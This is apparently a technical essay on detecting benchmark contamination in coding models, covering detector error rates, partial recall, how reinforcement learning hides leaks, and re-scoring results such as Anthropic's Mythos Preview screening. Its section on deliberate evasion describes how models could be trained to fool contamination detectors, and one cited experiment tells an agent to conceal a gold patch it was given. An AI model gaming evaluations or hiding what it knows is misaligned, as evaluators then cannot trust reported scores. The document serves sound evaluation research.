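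A small set of controls leaves a lot of uncertainty about the false-positive rate. If a detector flags four of 20 controls, the estimated rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. In the example above, the share of correct flags could be from about 30% to nearly 80%. Even with no flags on 60 controls, the false-positive rate could be almost 5%. Running 20 controls five times each gives less information than running 100 different controls once, because repeated trials on the same bug tend to give similar results.

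A detector that is unreliable on individual problems can still help to estimate how many fixes a model has memorised. If F is the share of all problems that it flags, then

b = (F − f) / (s − f)

In the example, F is 163/500, or 0.326, so b = (0.326 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.18, which is correct. But the formula requires s, the share of memorised fixes that the detector catches, and control problems can't provide it because by design the model has memorised none of them.

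### Training a model on known solutions

To measure the catch rate, an evaluator needs a model that has definitely memorised certain fixes. One approach is to split a set of recent problems randomly into two halves and train two copies of an open model, each on the fixes from a different half. Both copies then attempt every problem. Each problem is familiar to one copy and new to the other, but its difficulty and the number of possible repairs are the same in both cases. Any consistent difference in diversity, length or search behaviour must therefore come from the training.

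The evaluator would also have to check which patches each copy can reproduce. It would help to vary how often each fix appears in the training data, as Sela did with test problems.

Dong and colleagues used deliberate training to test detectors with short Python problems, and Wang and colleagues did the same with reasoning benchmarks. Three other studies involve code but did not test the signals described here.

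*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) comes closest to the design with two copies. Small models received 25 billion tokens of extra training, with and without five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and MBPP near the start. The advantage from seeing the problems rose sharply at first, then shrank to almost nothing as training continued. It returned after post-training on other material, exceeding two percentage points in nearly every case. A detector could therefore perform differently on the same model before and after post-training, so it should be tested on a model that has finished post-training.

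Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, studied what form leaked material must take to give a model an advantage on tasks such as writing code from a description and translating code between programming languages. For small models, they added test material to the training data themselves. For two larger models, LLaMA and StarCoder, they compared examples from the published training data with altered versions. The larger models gained a significant advantage only if the question and answer had appeared together, not if just one had appeared or both had appeared separately.

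This matters for repository repair because a snapshot of a project normally contains the repaired code without the bug report, while a pull request is more likely to link the two. A model may therefore learn less about a benchmark problem from a snapshot than from the pull request, and an experiment with deliberate training should try both. Yang and colleagues did not test bug repair, so their result may not apply to it.

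*RustMizan* (2026) trained several open models for ten passes over a set of security flaws in Rust programs. The trained models became better at detecting those flaws. Altering the code reduced their advantage in finding the faulty lines, but the trained Qwen models still did well at identifying whether a flaw was present. The models did not have to write repairs, so the study can't show what a memorised patch looks like.

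No published study appears to have trained a model on repository fixes and then measured how well diversity, output length or trajectories reveal that training. As a substitute, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) put the gold patch for SWE-bench Verified problems into an agent's instructions and told the agent not to reveal that it had the patch. This produces trajectories in which the agent certainly had the answer, and it requires no training, so outsiders can use it on closed models.

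An evaluator could use such runs to check whether a detector flags an agent that goes straight to the right file or uses a name it had no way of knowing. The runs would be less useful for setting a diversity cut-off, because an agent given the full patch can copy every line, while one relying on memory may recall only part of the fix. The detection rate from these runs is therefore likely to be too high. Telling the agent to hide the patch may also make it behave differently from one that remembers it.

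## Recalled solutions that the signals miss

A model that remembers only part of a fix has to write the rest itself, so its patches can vary as much as those of a model that hasn't memorised the fix. Training can also weaken the signs of memorisation that detectors look for, and a model can write convincing reasoning around an answer it already has. Most experiments on these problems use mathematics or science questions, and it is often unclear how far their results apply to code repair.

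### Remembering part of a fix

Song's claim that recall is all or nothing conflicts with the best evidence from code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for functions whose logic a model had memorised without memorising the text. They compared four open models before and after a late stage of training. They gave each version the first line of a function from the late-stage data, with some of the code before it, and had it write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original function and the two completions on about ten inputs.

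A function counted as memorised in this sense if it met three conditions:

- The later model's version gave the same results as the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- The earlier model's version did not.
- The later model's text had a BLEU similarity to the original below 0.75.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three criteria, depending on the model and programming language. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model's version had a completely different structure and a BLEU similarity of only 0.26, but its results matched the original's on 80% of the inputs. The earlier model's results never matched. For the largest model, comparing the text missed 92.2% of the functions that running the code had flagged.

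Gold similarity would miss recall of this kind. Diversity might detect it if a model restructured the code the same way every time, but each model wrote only one completion, at temperature 0, so the results don't show whether it would. The later models also had more general training, so some of the matches may reflect greater skill.

Running the code would be less useful for detecting recalled repairs. Matching behaviour suggested recall in this experiment because the prompts did not explain what the function should do. A bug report gives that explanation, and every patch that passes the tests must behave like the gold patch on the tested inputs. An evaluator would have to check behaviour that the task does not specify, such as a default value.

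*BloomAPR* (2025) studied program repair using Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects. When asked about individual bugs, the models could often name the cause and rebuild the fix from very small hints. But repair systems built on the same models reproduced the developers' exact fix much less often than they passed the tests. Systems that solved the bugs without recall would show the same gap, so the models' answers to direct questions are better evidence of partial recall. The graded results in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* also point to partial recall on SWE-bench Verified.

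Partial recall may be common for popular projects because a fix exists in many slightly different copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a memory from partly overlapping texts. In one of Meeus and colleagues' comparisons, functions that the model reproduced only in their logic had an average of 83 differently written near-equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

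A model may also recall a complete fix in some trials but not others. In this invented example, each of five trials produces either the gold patch or a different patch with a gold similarity of 0.35. Any two patches have a similarity of 0.4, unless both are the gold patch.

| Trials that produce the gold patch | Diversity | Gold similarity (g) | σ | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
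| 2 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

With Song's cut-off of 0.6, the model could write the exact gold patch in two of five trials without being flagged. Reporting the highest similarity to the gold patch as well as the average would reveal these matches, although a single match on a short fix may be chance.

When a model remembers only a fragment, the most useful sign is a detail it could not have found in the task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an agent, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, working on a scientific calculation. The agent considered an extra correction but left it out, despite a concern about the physics, because it believed its instructions prohibited it. The task contains no such instruction, and the researchers found no source for it in the agent's tool outputs. The agent's answer, 5.703, was within the range the hidden test accepted.

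An evaluator looking only at length, speed or opening words would probably have seen nothing unusual. But this is one case, and the agent may have invented the rule. An evaluator can also find such a detail only if it appears in the patch or in visible reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning after a leak

Wang and colleagues studied whether later training can hide an earlier leak of benchmark questions. They first fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that included half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. For Qwen, the leaked questions raised the average benchmark score from 38.4% to 47.2%.

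A short stage of reinforcement learning on other questions followed. It used GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors before and after this stage, averaging each detector's result over eight answers per question. The table gives the AUC of five of them for Qwen, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

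| Detector | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability of the answer, compared with a reference model | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Loss | Average probability of the tokens | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least likely tokens | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Max-K% | Probability of the most likely tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| CDD | Similarity of repeated answers | 0.56 | 0.55 |

After a longer run of 156 training steps, Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% all performed about as well as guessing. The model had not forgotten the leaked questions. After the short stage, it scored 45.6%, while a model with the same training but no leak scored 40.5%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining advantage at 7.1 percentage points, but they compare the model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. More fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the leak, so the cause was something specific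 to the reinforcement learning.

They traced it to clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the model's token probabilities. The AUC of the Loss detector fell to 0.61 with clipping but stayed at 0.73 without it. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model more confident in its correct answers, and that its answers to unseen questions have more room to improve, so seen and unseen questions become harder to tell apart. The mathematical argument assumes that the reinforcement learning includes the benchmark questions, so it doesn't fully cover the experiment with other questions.

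This result matters most to evaluators who can see token probabilities. CDD, the detector closest to Song's diversity measure, already performed so poorly before reinforcement learning that the training could not make it much worse.

Detection was also poor when the leak came at the end of training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with worked reasoning, CDD was near chance, and LiRA, the best detector overall, had an average AUC of only 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the model.

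All of this evidence comes from mathematics and science questions, and none of the ten detectors used output length, response time or trajectories. The leak still raised scores in both experiments, so comparing scores on old problems with scores on well-matched new ones might reveal it even when individual answers do not.

Comparing leaked and unleaked problems could underestimate the total effect of a leak in a model trained with GRPO. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the advantage from a leak faded with further training and returned with post-training. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks, but after GRPO they also did better on related benchmarks that had not leaked, including HumanEval for code.

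This experiment is one of the few to include code, but it tests only short Python problems and models of up to four billion parameters. Its error margins do not cover the variation between training runs.

### Self-Critique: asking for a different answer

Reinforcement learning can cause a leak if it rewards a model for solving benchmark problems. The model may never be trained on a written solution, in which case it memorises its own answer. Tao and colleagues looked for this kind of leak with a test they call Self-Critique, which asks a model for a second, different solution. A second answer that is too similar to the first suggests a leak.

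The test compares the two answers by their entropy, which measures how undecided the model was at each token. If p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v, then

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Each answer gives a list of entropies, E₁ or E₂, and the score is

score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter list / length of the longer list)

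The cosine is close to 1 when the high and low values fall in the same places. If one list is shorter, zeros at the end make up the difference. For example, if the first answer has entropies of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and the second has 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine is 0.95 and the length ratio is 3/4, so the score is their product, 0.71. If the second answer had been 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the model would have been most uncertain in a different place and the score would be only 0.29.

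Tao and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on half of the questions in two AIME contests and on two kinds of logic puzzle. The AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 across the eight combinations of model and question set. On a smaller model, three reinforcement learning methods gave about the same results. But each AIME contest has only 30 questions, and with 15 leaked and 15 clean, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.72 runs from about 0.54 to 0.90.

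Using the probabilities of only the three most likely tokens, the test had an AUC of 0.70 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.72 using the top 50. An outsider could therefore use it on any commercial model whose provider returns a few token probabilities.

On a repair task, the evaluator would show the model its own patch and ask for a different one. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would probably face two difficulties. If a bug has only one workable fix, a model that hasn't memorised it would also struggle to find a second. And the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified are probably in the training data used before reinforcement learning, which could make the method less effective. GSM8K has leaked widely into such data, and Self-Critique worked much better on the GSM8K questions with the weakest signs of earlier exposure.

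### Reasoning around a known answer

Reasoning can hide recall because a model that reasons well gets both familiar and unfamiliar problems right. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) made two models answer immediately, without reasoning, and compared their results on original problems, reworded versions and versions with different numbers. The problems came from MATH, which the developers of both models had confirmed using for training, and GSM1K, which was newer than the models.

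| Model and problems | Original | Reworded | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

Both models did much better on the MATH problems they had seen than on equivalent ones with new numbers. Changing the numbers made little difference on the unseen GSM1K problems. When Lan and colleagues allowed full reasoning, the gap between original and altered problems disappeared.

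The method also worked after the kind of training that made Wang and colleagues' detectors fail. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reworded benchmark problems and then applied GRPO. Their test found strong evidence of contamination for the problems in the training data and little for the rest. However, it can only assess a whole set of problems. Qwen2.5-Math got 31.3% of the altered MATH problems right without reasoning, so a correct answer to a single problem does not prove contamination.

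Interrupting a model's reasoning can show whether it already knew the fix. A fuller test for a repair task would also alter the reasoning and include control problems:

1. Choose a model whose reasoning the evaluator can read and edit, and delete any suggested fix from the bug report.
2. Save the model's reasoning up to the point where it first drafts a patch.
3. Ask for a patch after all of this reasoning, after the first half and after none.
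4. Replace the diagnosis with a wrong one that contains no code, and ask again.
5. Run each version several times, on the suspect problem and on control problems that the model can solve.

The saved reasoning should stop before the first draft of the patch, because the model might copy any patch it contains. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models tend to follow an answer written in their reasoning, even when their own calculation gives a different and correct one.

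The comparison needs versions with full reasoning and with no reasoning. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), which studied coding tasks, points out that writing a new answer from saved reasoning can itself change whether the answer is correct. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that unfinished reasoning can be worse than none, although the harm was smaller for code than for ordinary language. So a bad patch after half the reasoning doesn't show that the model needed the other half.

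These invented results show how an evaluator might interpret the test. Each figure is the number of patches, out of 20, that match the developers' fix.

| Reasoning supplied | Suspect problem | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 18 |
| None | 18 | 5 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 17 | 3 |

The model usually needed reasoning to fix the control problem but not the suspect one, which suggests that it already knew the suspect fix. If it had also usually fixed the control without reasoning, the more likely explanation would be that bugs of this kind are easy.

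Without controls, the test would wrongly flag many solutions as memorised, because models often write reasoning they don't need. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* kept only the first half of the reasoning and found no significant change in correctness for any of four models on three benchmarks. Yet one of those models was more accurate with reasoning than without it on all three. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced single steps with text from unrelated problems. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points for one type of step, compared with about two points for other steps.

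The test can also miss recall that happens during the reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned the `edit_only` parameter partway through its analysis, so cutting or changing that passage might well change the patch, even though the passage itself would depend on memory. The same applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to recall the gold patch only after building its own solution. In such cases, the evaluator has to trace where each detail came from.

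### Deliberate evasion

A company that knew how a detector worked could train a model to evade it. Researchers have demonstrated some ways to do this, but not the ones that would defeat most of Song's signals.

| Training | Checks it could defeat | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded copies of the test problems | Completing the original text, or rewording the problem | Shown on mathematics and other question sets |
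| Reinforcement learning after a leak | Token probabilities | Shown on mathematics and science |
| Several versions of each fix | Diversity and gold similarity | Speculation |
| Analysis before a recalled patch | Opening words, length and response time | Speculation |
| Unnecessary searches before an edit | Trajectory | Speculation |

In a *CleanScore* (2026) experiment, leaking test questions raised a model's accuracy by 49 percentage points on the original wording and by 51 on reworded versions. An evaluator who expected memorised answers to fail after rewording would have missed the leak.

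A study by He and colleagues compared several detectors on reworded mathematics problems, using Qwen-2.5-7B. A test of whether the model could complete the text caught only 16.7% of the contaminated problems. A measure of how similar the model's repeated outputs were, much like CDD, caught 62.6% but also flagged 45.3% of the clean problems. Their method, which measures how early an answer forms inside the model, caught 63.1% of the contaminated problems and flagged only 2.2% of the clean ones. It may therefore still work when problems are reworded, at least on mathematics problems and for evaluators with full access to the model.

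Reworded test questions can also enter training data without any apparent plan to evade detection. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the training data for its model, Soofi S, contained reworded questions, in English and German, from GPQA, a science benchmark. The model's GPQA scores rose too gradually during training to stand out. Outsiders found the questions because the dataset was public.

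Song raises the possibility of "fake diversity", where a model changes the surface of a patch but keeps the memorised logic. Song thinks this is unlikely because code's structure is harder to change than its wording, but the models that Meeus and colleagues tested restructured memorised logic without being trained to. Even a small change, such as splitting one condition into two nested checks, changes the syntax tree but not what the code does. A company could also train a model on several equivalent versions of each fix, just as Lan and colleagues used six reworded versions of each question.

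The other signals would be even easier to fake. If Claude Opus 4.6's short answers to django-11451 were preceded by 1,000 tokens of analysis starting with "Looking at", they would count as "full reasoning" under Song's rule. At the speed in Song's data, they would take about 17 seconds, which is within the range of the six unflagged problems. Ordinary training to explain code changes could have the same effect without any intent to deceive. The patches would be unchanged, so diversity and gold similarity would still flag them.

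Altered problems are harder to prepare a model for when the evaluator keeps them private. Lan and colleagues did not publish their versions with different numbers, so a developer could not train on those particular answers. For repair tasks, the equivalent is a private set of bugs whose correct fixes differ from the public ones. A developer could still train on many similar alterations, but a model that learned to handle all of them would be learning to repair the code.

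## Re-scoring a benchmark after problems are flagged

Once a detector has flagged some problems, the evaluator has to decide whether and how to adjust the benchmark score. Some flags will be wrong and the detector will miss some recalled fixes, so there is no single correct adjustment. Depending on the rule the evaluator chooses, the same flags can leave the score almost unchanged or cut it by ten percentage points.

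### What to do with a flagged problem

Suppose a model solves 450 of 500 problems. A detector flags 50 problems, of which the model solved 48.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every problem | 450/500 | 90.0% |
| Drop the flagged problems | 402/450 | 89.3% |
| Count the flagged problems as failures | 402/500 | 80.4% |

Dropping the flagged problems gives the model's score on the remaining ones. This may differ from what it would have scored on the whole benchmark without recall, because the flagged problems may be easier or harder than the rest. Counting the flagged problems as failures assumes that the model couldn't have fixed any of those bugs without recall. If the detector caught every recalled fix, the score without recall is between 80.4% and 90.0%. If it missed some, the score could be below 80.4%.

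An evaluator can also run the flagged problems again after removing the source of the answer. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic did this for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. An improved check found 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran the 11 again, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it more than three times as much.

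When a model recalls a memorised answer, there is no web page to block, so the nearest equivalent is to alter the problem so that the right answer changes. Anthropic altered 100 questions about charts in this way when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, and three companies' models all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Anthropic couldn't easily write equivalent questions for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

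### Comparing models on the same problems

A flag applies to one problem, one model version and one date, because successive versions train on different data, which can include problems that earlier versions had not seen. Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic couldn't rule out some contamination when it tested the model on mathematics from papers posted that month. A bug fixed in May 2026 could be a control problem for Mythos Preview, which came out in April, but not for Fable 5.1.

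Flags differ between models, so dropping only the problems flagged for the model under suspicion biases the comparison against it. A patch close to the gold patch usually passes, so most of a model's flagged problems are ones it solved. In an invented example, models A and B each solve 80 of 100 problems. The detector flags 20 solved problems for each model, including ten flagged for both, and each model solves 14 of the other's 20. Dropping only A's flagged problems leaves A with 60 of 80 solved and B with 66 of 80.

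| Problems dropped | Problems left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Those flagged for A | 80 | 75% | 82.5% |
| Those flagged for either model | 70 | 80% | 80% |

Dropping only the problems flagged for model A makes two equal models look 7.5 points apart. It is fairer to drop every problem flagged for any model and then score all the models on the remaining problems.

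Removing a problem for every model when any attempt at it is flagged has two drawbacks. Adding another model to the comparison changes which problems remain, so filtered scores from two reports are not comparable unless both used the same set of problems. False flags also accumulate across attempts. If each attempt made without recall has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, and three models each make five independent attempts per problem, the evaluator will lose about 14% of the problems that no model recalled.

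### Anthropic's screening of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used this rule in April 2026 to check whether memorisation explained Mythos Preview's large lead over Claude Opus 4.6. It screened three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

| Benchmark | Problems screened | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
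| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |

Anthropic filters benchmark material out of its training data, but it still found signs of memorisation in all three. The screening worked as follows:

1. An auditor, itself a Claude model, compared each patch with the gold patch and gave it a memorisation probability from 0 to 1. It looked for signs such as distinctive matching comments, or code copied word for word where other solutions were possible. Its instructions told it to discount any overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway.
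2. A separate rule flagged patches whose comments substantially copied those in the gold patch.
3. Both checks covered every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older Claude models. One flagged attempt was enough to flag the problem.
4. Anthropic dropped the flagged problems for all three models and re-scored them on the rest.
5. It repeated the calculation across the full range of thresholds for the auditor's probability.

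Anthropic set its reference threshold at 0.7 to catch as many memorised fixes as possible, accepting more false flags. This removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every threshold, though the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems were left. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

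Telling the auditor to discount unavoidable overlap is sensible, because some problems force a particular fix. But Anthropic reports no test of the auditor on control problems, so its false-positive rate is unknown. A score of 0.7 also does not mean that 70% of patches with that score are memorised.

The screen uses only finished patches, not output length, response time or diversity across attempts. Anthropic could have added all three, since it had several attempts at each problem and can read reasoning that outsiders never see. Checking patches can catch late recall, as it did with the developers' helper functions, but it is likely to miss a remembered fix written in different code.

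Anthropic used output length to look for memorisation in BrowseComp. Without tools or a thinking stage, Mythos Preview answered 24.0% correctly, but some of its outputs were long and contained real deduction. Among outputs of 5,000 tokens or fewer, 15.1% of the answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. The bound is not strict, because a model can also recall an answer in a long output.

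### How much the filtered scores can show

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro was certain to survive the 0.7 threshold. The lead was 24.4 points, or about 178 problems, and the filter removed at most 15% of the benchmark, or about 110 problems. Even if Mythos Preview had solved all 110 and Opus 4.6 had solved none, Mythos Preview would still have led by 68 problems out of the remaining 621, or 11 points. The useful evidence is therefore how far the lead fell.

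Removing the flagged problems can also reduce the overall lead only slightly even when the lead on those problems is very large. Anthropic doesn't give the exact fall for each benchmark, but if the filter removed 10% of Verified and the lead there fell by the full 3.5 points, Mythos Preview would lead by 9.6 points on the remaining problems and by about 45 points on the flagged ones.

In Anthropic's charts, Mythos Preview's pass rate similarly stays roughly level as the filter relaxes and flagged problems return, while the older models' rates fall. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems, which the older models did not solve independently.

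The pattern has other possible explanations. A stronger model may be able to work out more of the hard problems. The screen's method of selecting problems could also contribute. If most flags came from Mythos Preview's own patches, the flagged group would be mostly problems it had solved, whether or not it recalled the fixes. Flag counts for each model would help test this, but Anthropic did not publish them.

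### An objection and its simulation

A lead that holds at every threshold may still come from recall if the detector is flawed. In *anthropic-error*, kmdupr33 published a short simulation where the whole lead comes from recall yet survives the filter.

The simulated Opus 4.6 solves about 80% of 500 problems, and each problem gets a random memorisation probability between 0.05 and 0.9. The simulated Mythos Preview has the same results and probabilities, except that it also solves about half of the problems Opus failed, purely by recall. Its memorisation probabilities for those problems are higher by 0.1 to 0.65, capped at 0.9. Mythos Preview therefore scores about 90%, ten points more than Opus 4.6.

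However, the code filters each model by its own probabilities, whereas Anthropic scored all the models on the same remaining problems. The table shows the average lead under each rule, given the simulation's assumptions.

| Threshold | Problems left for Mythos Preview | Lead, each model filtered separately | Lead, same problems for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
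| 0.7 | 72% | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 49% | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 27% | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 stays almost flat only when the code filters the two models separately. Suppose a perfect detector flags the 50 recalled fixes and nothing else. With separate filtering, Mythos Preview scores 400/450 (88.9%) and Opus 4.6 scores 400/500 (80%), because the 50 recalled problems are removed from Mythos Preview's total but still count as failures for Opus 4.6. If both models are scored on the same 450 problems, each gets 88.9% and the lead disappears.

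The simulation therefore doesn't reproduce Anthropic's result. Under Anthropic's rule, the same assumptions make the lead shrink steadily as the filter tightens, as it should with a useful detector. Some of the assumptions are also unrealistic. At a threshold of 0.7, the simulated filter removes 28% of the problems, about two to three times as many as Anthropic's. The simulation gives Opus's failed patches the same range of probabilities as its successful ones, although failed patches should resemble the gold patch less often.

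The objection still holds if the detector can't recognise the kind of recall that occurred. Suppose again that recall explains the whole ten-point lead, or 50 problems out of 500, and that the filter drops 50 problems for both models. Apart from any recalled problems, the filter drops only those that both models solved or both failed.

| Recalled fixes among the 50 dropped | Lead on the other 450 problems |
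|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 6.7 points |
| 45 | 1.1 points |

If the detector does no better than chance, it catches five of the 50 recalled fixes and the lead doesn't change. If it catches 20, the lead falls by 3.3 points, close to the largest fall Anthropic found. The lead would fall just as much if recall explained only 40% of it and the detector caught every recalled fix. The filtered scores alone can't distinguish these two cases.

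Trying every threshold changes how strict the auditor is, but not which kinds of recall it can recognise. If it gives a reworded but memorised patch a 0.05 probability of being memorised, that patch will go unflagged at all but the strictest thresholds. An evaluator would need to know how many memorised fixes the auditor catches, which requires testing it on a model trained on known fixes.

### Evidence from problems the model has not seen

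Anthropic's other argument doesn't depend on the detector. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that do not appear in any training data, so the model had no published fix to recall. This is a better kind of evidence, but Anthropic's discussion of memorisation doesn't name those benchmarks or give their scores, so outsiders can't check whether the lead there is as large as on the public ones.

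Anthropic gives scores for one public test that Mythos Preview could not have seen, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which was held after its training data ended. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. The improvement in mathematics was clearly real, but it is little help in estimating how much of the lead in repository repair came from recall.

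Results for later models allow a comparison closer to repository repair. CursorBench takes its coding tasks from Cursor's internal use and external traffic. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 8.6 points on CursorBench and by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. In September, it reported that Fable 5.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.2 points on a newer version of CursorBench and by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Pro.

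Recall of public fixes could produce this difference, but so could differences between the tasks. The test conditions also differ, since Cursor ran all the models in its own agent program, while Anthropic generally takes other companies' Pro scores from those companies' reports or from public leaderboards.

*How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, estimates that Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead of the general trend on many benchmarks but about three months ahead on Pro. It notes that the estimates are uncertain and mentions possible memorisation, but a model that is particularly good at coding could show the same pattern.

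Gains on unseen problems make it unlikely that recall explains the whole improvement, but recall could still have added several points to the public scores.

### Later reports on Claude models

Anthropic published less about its screening of the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote from the model's announcement saying that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds when problems with signs of memorisation are excluded. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing neither the list of flagged problems nor the score without them.

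The footnote also doesn't cover the post's main comparison, between Opus 4.7 (64.3%) and GPT-5.5 (58.6%) on Pro. A fair filter for that comparison would need patches from both companies' models. OpenAI had raised memorisation in its GPT-5.5 release note but, according to the post, did not disclose whether GPT-5.5 showed the same signs.

In June, Anthropic referred readers of its Fable 5 report to the Mythos Preview screening and gave no filtered scores for the new model, so readers can't tell whether it screened Fable 5's patches. Anthropic also changed its description of SWE-bench Pro, from having "no public ground-truth leakage" in April to having "reduced" leakage in June. The April description was hard to reconcile with the signs of memorisation that Anthropic found in Pro at the time.

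The September report on Fable 5.1 leaves out SWE-bench Verified, and its section on the other SWE-bench tests doesn't mention memorisation screening. Anthropic added DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, and Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on it. But Anthropic found that DeepSWE's hidden tests, often written for a single reference solution, had rejected some valid answers.

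### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a re-scored benchmark only if the evaluator publishes enough detail to repeat the calculation. A report should include:

- The exact version of every model, including the auditor, and the dates of the trials. Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview screening names one of the older models as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one place and Sonnet 4.6 in others.
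- The identifier of each flagged problem, and which model's patch caused the flag.
- The rule for dropping problems, and how many remain at each threshold.
- Each model's score on all the problems, on the remaining problems, and with the flagged problems counted as failures.
- The detector's false-positive rate on control problems and its catch rate on fixes known to be memorised, or a statement that nobody has measured them.
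- Any flagged problems that also have faulty tests, where recall matters most.
- Scores on comparable problems that the models could not have seen.
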